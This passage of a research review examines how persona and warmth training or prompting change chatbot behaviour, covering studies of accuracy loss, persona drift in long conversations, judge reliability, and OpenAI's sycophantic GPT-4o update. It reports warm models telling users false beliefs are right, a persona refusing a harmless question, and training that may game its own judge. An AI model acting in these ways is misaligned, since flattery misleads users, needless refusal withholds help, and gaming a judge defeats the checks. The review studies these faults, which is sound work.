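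The warm models made more errors than the originals. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The increase was larger, at 11 points, when the user expressed a false belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one says it is sorry they feel down and tells them they're right. The second answer is false in any style, so marking it wrong doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

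The warm models did about as well as the originals on multiple-choice questions and mathematics, apart from the smaller Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the multiple-choice test. Their extra errors therefore probably did not come from a general loss of ability. To test whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Prompting for warmth also tended to increase errors, but by less than training for it, and less consistently.

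Shi and colleagues argue that isolating the effect of warmth requires a model trained on the original ChatGPT replies. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each on 15,870 conversations containing these replies, and made a warm version of the same data. They also trained the models on 4,803 examples with warm replies, on subjects that matched the tests.

Both studies used the same three sets of factual questions, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three sets, in percentage points, calculated from Shi and colleagues' published scores.

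| Model | ChatGPT replies, unchanged | ChatGPT replies, made warm | Matching subjects, warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | −9.0 | −5.3 | −0.7 |

Training on unchanged replies caused most of the drop in test performance. Warmth made the drop slightly larger in two models and much smaller in the third. When the training conversations covered the same subjects as the tests, warm training caused almost no drop. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests rather than warmth. Their evidence is strong for small models on these tests.

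It doesn't refute the earlier result, however. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models were larger, and training on the same conversations didn't consistently harm them. Perhaps almost any fine-tuning makes small models less accurate, while warmth has its own effect in large ones. Or perhaps training on cold, concise replies helped the models answer factual questions, which offset damage that the training would otherwise have done. Training a large model on the unchanged replies would help decide between these explanations.

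The new study is also a weak test of agreement with false beliefs, where warmth seemed to do most harm. On its sycophancy test, the untrained models avoided the flattering answer only 4% to 6% of the time, so warmth could hardly make them worse. However, in a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, warm training on matching subjects lowered honesty in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. A version with tones suited to each subject, such as firm for false beliefs and professional for medicine, did better than the uniformly warm version in every case.

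Training a chatbot to be warm can change the content of its replies, but how much of the change is due to warmth depends on the model, the training data and the question. To measure this, a developer needs at least three versions of the chatbot: the original, one trained on neutral replies, and one trained on the same replies rewritten in the trait's style. Comparing only the original and the trait-trained version can't separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the training itself.

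### Expert personas and factual accuracy

A persona in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so damage from training can't explain a change in accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave models personas such as an expert mathematician or writer. Accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one, so telling a model it is an expert evidently doesn't give it expertise.

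On MT-Bench, a set of open questions in eight categories, however, long expert personas raised an LLM judge's scores in five. Scores rose by 0.65 points out of 10 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and technology, but fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to a more structured format, which the judge prefers, rather than to added knowledge. In a writing example, the score for a request for feedback on a financial report rose from 7 to 9 when the persona version added a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list of what to comment on. The judge's single score includes credit for both the list, which is arguably useful content, and the polite opening, which is mostly style.

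In the same study, ordinary models usually did better with an expert persona that matched the task than with a random one. For models trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, almost any persona raised scores in reasoning, coding and science, so the extra text seems to have mattered more than the expertise. A test of a persona prompt should therefore include an irrelevant persona of similar length.

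Other studies have found little overall effect. Hu and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found no reliable benefit across 162 roles. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four kinds of prompt on 1,140 open questions, with 38 expert roles, and found only small differences in overall quality, but these were averages of larger changes that partly cancelled out. Replies with a persona seemed more expert and were better structured, but they were less direct and harder to read. Personas did best on advice in fields such as medicine and psychology, while the plain prompt often did better when the user wanted a concept explained.

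## Long conversations and chatbots in public use

Some faults appear only over time, so a test of single replies can't detect them. If the gloomy baker recommends a walk on the beach, that is a good reply the first time but a tiresome one by the fifth. A chatbot can also lose its character so gradually that no single message looks wrong. Contradictions become possible in more places as the conversation grows, since a chatbot's sixtieth message can conflict with any of its previous 59.

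### A stored conversation before every question

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured how seven language models changed over conversations of 102 rounds, each made up of one user message and the reply. The models ranged from a small version of Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the hunter Gaston and the spaceship computer HAL 9000, and also answered without a persona.

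The conversations were either interviews or tasks. In the interviews, the user asked about the character's childhood, favourite book and so on. In the task conversations, the user sent requests that people had made to language models, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon.

The researchers reused stored conversations because holding a new long one before each of several hundred test questions would have cost too much. Each model held each conversation twice, with the user's messages in a different order each time. The researchers cut these conversations off at ten lengths, from 0 to 102 rounds, and placed each shortened version before every test question. The model then answered the question as if it were the user's next message. Because the persona and the question stayed the same, a consistent difference between the answers after 0 and 102 rounds must come from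 the stored conversation.

The researchers fixed the user's messages in advance, so the user never follows up on a reply or complains about one. The experiment therefore measures how a long history affects a model, but gives little evidence about whether the model can follow one developing discussion.

### What faded and what improved

An LLM judge, Atla Selene Mini, rated how well every reply in the stored conversations fit the character in three ways: knowledge of the character's background, style, and avoidance of remarks such as "as a language model". The other tests used new questions. The table shows how the persona models changed as the conversation got longer.

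| Test | After interviews | After task conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the character | Fell, significantly only in the last rounds | Fell, significantly from round 7 |
| Questions about the character | Fell | Fell about as much |
| Personality questions | Moved away from the character and towards the model without a persona | Moved even closer to the model without a persona |
| General instructions | Improved | Improved, then got worse |
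| Precise instructions that a program can check | No steady trend | Declined, mostly within the margin of error |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Rose | Rose less |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Rose | Fell |

A conversation of over 100 rounds is longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The early decline in task conversations matters more in practice, since it is not unusual for conversations to reach a seventh round.

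Luz de Araujo and colleagues show most of these changes only in charts, but they give a number for how similar replies with a persona became to replies without one. They used software to find words and combinations of words that distinguished the two. Gaston's replies contained "Magnificent", for example, while the model without a persona tended to call itself an AI. After the full conversation, the software found 41% fewer such patterns (95% confidence interval 36.5% to 45.7%). The characters' typical words became rarer and the ordinary assistant's became more common, so the models were returning to their default manner rather than breaking down.

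Models with a persona at first followed general instructions less well than models without one, but they caught up as the persona faded. They were also less accurate on precise instructions in most rounds. In long task conversations this gap in accuracy closed too, but only because the models without a persona got worse. A developer who saw only the shrinking gap might think the persona had become harmless.

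A persona can lead a chatbot to refuse a harmless question. One of the safety questions asks for Minnie Mouse's home address. Without a persona, Gemini explained that she lives in a fictional world, often in Mickey's Toontown. As the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, it replied that it was not a Disney character's personal assistant and wouldn't hand out people's addresses. This reply is in character and on topic, but it doesn't answer the question.

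Larger models stayed in character better. Across three size classes, each step up reduced the loss on questions about the character by about 18 percentage points and narrowed the gap between persona and no persona on general instructions by about 9 points. The top class contains only Gemini, however, so Google's training methods may account for part of this. Gemini's gaps were still significant.

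### How far to trust the scores

To check the judge, one of the researchers rated 50 items for each kind of score.

| What the judge decided | Exact agreement | Further measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the character, 1 to 5 | 64% | 94% within one point |
| Personality, 1 to 5 | 62% | 88% within one point |
| Better answer to a question about the character | 72% | kappa 0.44 |
| Better answer to a general instruction | 58% | kappa 0.12 |
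| Whether a reply is a refusal | 98% | kappa 0.96 |

Agreement within one point is easy to reach on a five-point scale, since a judge that gave every reply a 4 would be within one point of any human score from 3 to 5. The decline in fit with the character is still believable, because the judge's random errors largely cancel out over thousands of replies.

The result for general instructions is weaker. Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute the kappa of 0.12 to pairs of answers that were often equally good or equally bad. If so, the judge and the researcher had little basis for choosing between them, and there was little basis for comparing the models either. The results for precise instructions are better evidence that personas interfere with the task, because a program marked those answers.

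### Why characters fade

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the persona description's effect weakens as the conversation grows, because the model receives the description only once, at the beginning. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of conversation still had different effects at the same number of tokens.

Another possibility is that a model imitates its own earlier replies. In an interview, its replies keep describing the character's life and opinions, while a request for shortbread invites a recipe that any assistant could have written. After several such recipes, the model has several examples of replying without the persona to imitate. Researchers could test this by giving a model with Gaston's persona the stored conversation from the model without a persona. If it immediately stopped sounding like Gaston, imitation would be a likely cause.

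*Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) also found that the ability to maintain personality traits varied significantly with the combination of model and type of conversation. A developer should therefore test a chatbot in the kind of conversation it will have. For example, an interview would be a poor test of a tutor that is supposed to answer questions with further questions.

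### Three measures of consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues tried to train chatbots not to drift. The chatbots play people, such as a patient in therapy, a student or a stranger making conversation, so that developers can train and test other chatbots on them. A simulated patient with depression tends to stop acting depressed after a few kind words, which makes it of little use for this purpose.

In this study, Llama 3.1 70B judges whether each line agrees with the persona (prompt-to-line consistency) and with the speaker's earlier lines (line-to-line consistency). The line-to-line score is

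$$C = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of lines, and $J(r_i, r_t)$ is 1 if lines $i$ and $t$ are compatible and 0 if they conflict. Because the formula takes the minimum, a single conflict makes a line count as inconsistent. For the third measure, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona, and the chatbot answers them at each point in the conversation. The prompt for these answers repeats the persona, so a chatbot could look up the right answers there even while its conversation contradicts them.

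In longer conversations, two of the three models tested became less consistent with their personas but more consistent with their own earlier lines. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that lines that contradict the persona tend to agree with each other. If the baker, who never learned to swim, starts describing his daily swim, every later mention of swimming will match the first. A measure of line-to-line consistency can therefore give a chatbot a high score even when it has departed from its persona.

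Drift wasn't universal, though. As conversations grew from 10 to 60 lines, prompt-to-line consistency for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.74 to 0.57 when it played a patient, but rose from 0.49 to 0.71 in open-ended chat. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, scored 0.95 or more as students and chat partners, but only 0.64 and 0.46, respectively, as patients. This may be partly because developers train models to be cheerful and helpful, which suits a chat partner better than a patient with depression.

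People rated sample lines from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted 4 or more as consistent. The judge agreed with people more than they agreed with each other, though the published tables and the accompanying text give different figures. In the tables, the judge agreed with people 80.0% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.55, while people agreed with each other 72.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. The text gives 76.7% and 0.40 for the judge, and 69.2% and 0.06 for people.

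The individual results are harder to accept. The table lists 49.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.504 for the multiple-choice measure in open-ended chat. Kappa can't exceed the raw agreement it corrects, so these two figures can't describe the same set of judgments.

### What the training improved

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning. The model wrote lines in a conversation, the judge scored each one for prompt-to-line consistency, and training made high-scoring lines more likely. The table compares the resulting model with the untrained model and with one trained to imitate existing conversations.

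| Role | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

Reinforcement learning cut the share of inconsistent lines from 38% to 2% for the chat partner, from 18% to under 1% for the student and from 34% to 10% for the patient. Imitation worked just as well for the chat partner. This is not surprising, because many of the imitated conversations came from Mistral 7B, which was already very consistent in that role (0.955). The trained patient still drifted a little, with consistency falling from 0.95 at 10 lines to 0.88 at 60.

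The same judge provided both the training reward and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce lines that this judge scores highly. The judge also made mistakes. It had to answer "yes" if a line contradicted the persona. In one published conversation, a student who likes to connect ideas from different subjects does so. The judge's explanations repeatedly describe the lines as fitting this learning style, yet three of the explanations end in "yes", and the student scores only 0.4. Training could raise such a score without making the student more consistent.

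### Whether consistency brought relevance

The training didn't reward the model for answering the other speaker. Like the contradiction detectors, the judge evaluated each line without the conversation, so it couldn't penalise off-topic or repeated remarks.

In one very repetitive published conversation, a social work student called Anaís, who loves cooking, talks to a chef. In five lines she keeps returning to the power of food to connect people, and she twice thanks him for his interest in her story. She scores a perfect 1.0, although a person would notice the repetition by the third line.

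After training, Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the general quality of ten conversations for each role. Relevance was 80% of the maximum for the chat partner, 75% for the student and 60% for the patient. Coherence was 96%, 90% and 50%, respectively. They didn't publish the same ratings for the untrained model, so the effect of training on relevance is unknown. The patient's results show that a chatbot can agree with its persona in nine lines out of ten and still be only moderately relevant and coherent.

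The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 22.9% before training and 22.5% after. The training evidently did little harm to ordinary answers, but the test uses single requests and no persona. By contrast, the training in *Score Before You Speak* raised both relevance and persona consistency.

### A flattering update that passed its tests

Public chatbots provide a different kind of evidence because millions of people use them for purposes no test designer anticipated. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an unwanted trait reached the public. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

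The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behaviour. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users receive the new version and their reactions are compared with those of other users, and people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the new version felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of OpenAI's release checks tested for flattery. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

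An A/B test normally assigns users at random, so it can show that a new version causes more approving reactions. But people may approve of a reply because it is good or because it flatters them, and a thumbs-up looks the same in both cases. In its first statement, which the company's forum reproduces as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Approving replies to a rash plan may be pleasant at first but could do real harm if they continue for weeks.

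Separate scores for relevance and coherence would probably have missed the problem too. A reply that praises a bad idea can address the last message, make sense and agree with everything the user has said. To catch replies like this, a developer has to test for the unwanted trait directly, and OpenAI promised to add such a test to its release checks.

OpenAI is less certain about the cause. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. To confirm this, it would have to train versions of the model that each leave out one change, then compare how much they flatter. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison.

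### Goblins in unrelated answers

A later case is closer to persona overuse. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, beginning with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. The company traced part of the habit to its training of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, where it had unknowingly given especially high rewards to such metaphors. The habit also appeared outside that setting, with GPT-5.5 often mentioning goblins during early testing in Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers.

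The fault was how often creatures such as goblins appeared in replies, and no sharp drop in a test score alerted OpenAI to it. OpenAI points out that a single "little goblin" in an answer can be harmless or even charming. A judge who saw only one such reply would have little reason to mark it down, and it might well answer the question perfectly.

A small test can miss a habit of this kind. Suppose that goblins used to be mentioned in 1 answer in 1,000 and are now mentioned in 3. A test of 100 answers would contain no mention of goblins about 74% of the time, since $0.997^{100} \approx 0.74$. In a million public conversations with one answer each, the number of answers mentioning them would rise from about 1,000 to 3,000, which anyone counting the word would notice. A developer who doesn't know which word to count could compare how often every word appears before and after an update, much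 as Luz de Araujo and colleagues' software searched for words that distinguished a persona.

### What conversation logs can and can't show

Researchers could study faults in role-play and companion chatbots the way Finch and colleagues studied them in students' conversations, by taking a sample of real conversations and marking each reply that ignores the user, changes the subject for no reason or contradicts an earlier message. This would show how common the faults are in actual use and how they develop over weeks. The researchers would also need the persona and any stored memories to distinguish replies that depart from the persona from replies that faithfully follow an inconsistent one.

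Such counts seldom show that the persona caused the faults. Users choose their chatbot's persona, and someone who wants romantic role-play with a vampire will have different conversations from someone who wants help with a tax form. If the vampire persona goes off topic more often, the cause may be the persona, the subject matter or the user, who may not mind changing the subject. Companies also update models without changing their names, so a difference between replies in March and June may come from an update rather than the length of the conversation.

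Long conversations are also the ones that people chose to continue. Suppose that half of 100 conversations have 20% off-topic replies throughout and the other half have 5%. The average at the start is 12.5%. If 40 of the 50 users in the worse half give up, 10 of those conversations and 50 better ones remain, and the average falls to

$$\frac{10 \times 20\% + 50 \times 5\%}{60} = 7.5\%$$

The chatbot seems to improve over time, although no individual conversation has changed. Regenerated replies can also make it look better than it is. If an app lets users reject a reply and ask for another, but saves only the one they accept, its logs will understate how often the chatbot goes wrong.

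A company could avoid most of these problems by switching a persona on or off at random for users who agree to take part, and counting off-topic replies to everyone who started, including those who left early. An easier option is to combine real logs with Luz de Araujo and colleagues' method. Researchers could take real conversations, with the users' permission, cut them off at different points, and have the same model write the next reply with and without the persona. Both replies would answer the same user after the same history. The stored messages would still reflect the original persona, so the comparison would show the persona prompt's effect at that point rather than its cumulative effect since the conversation began.
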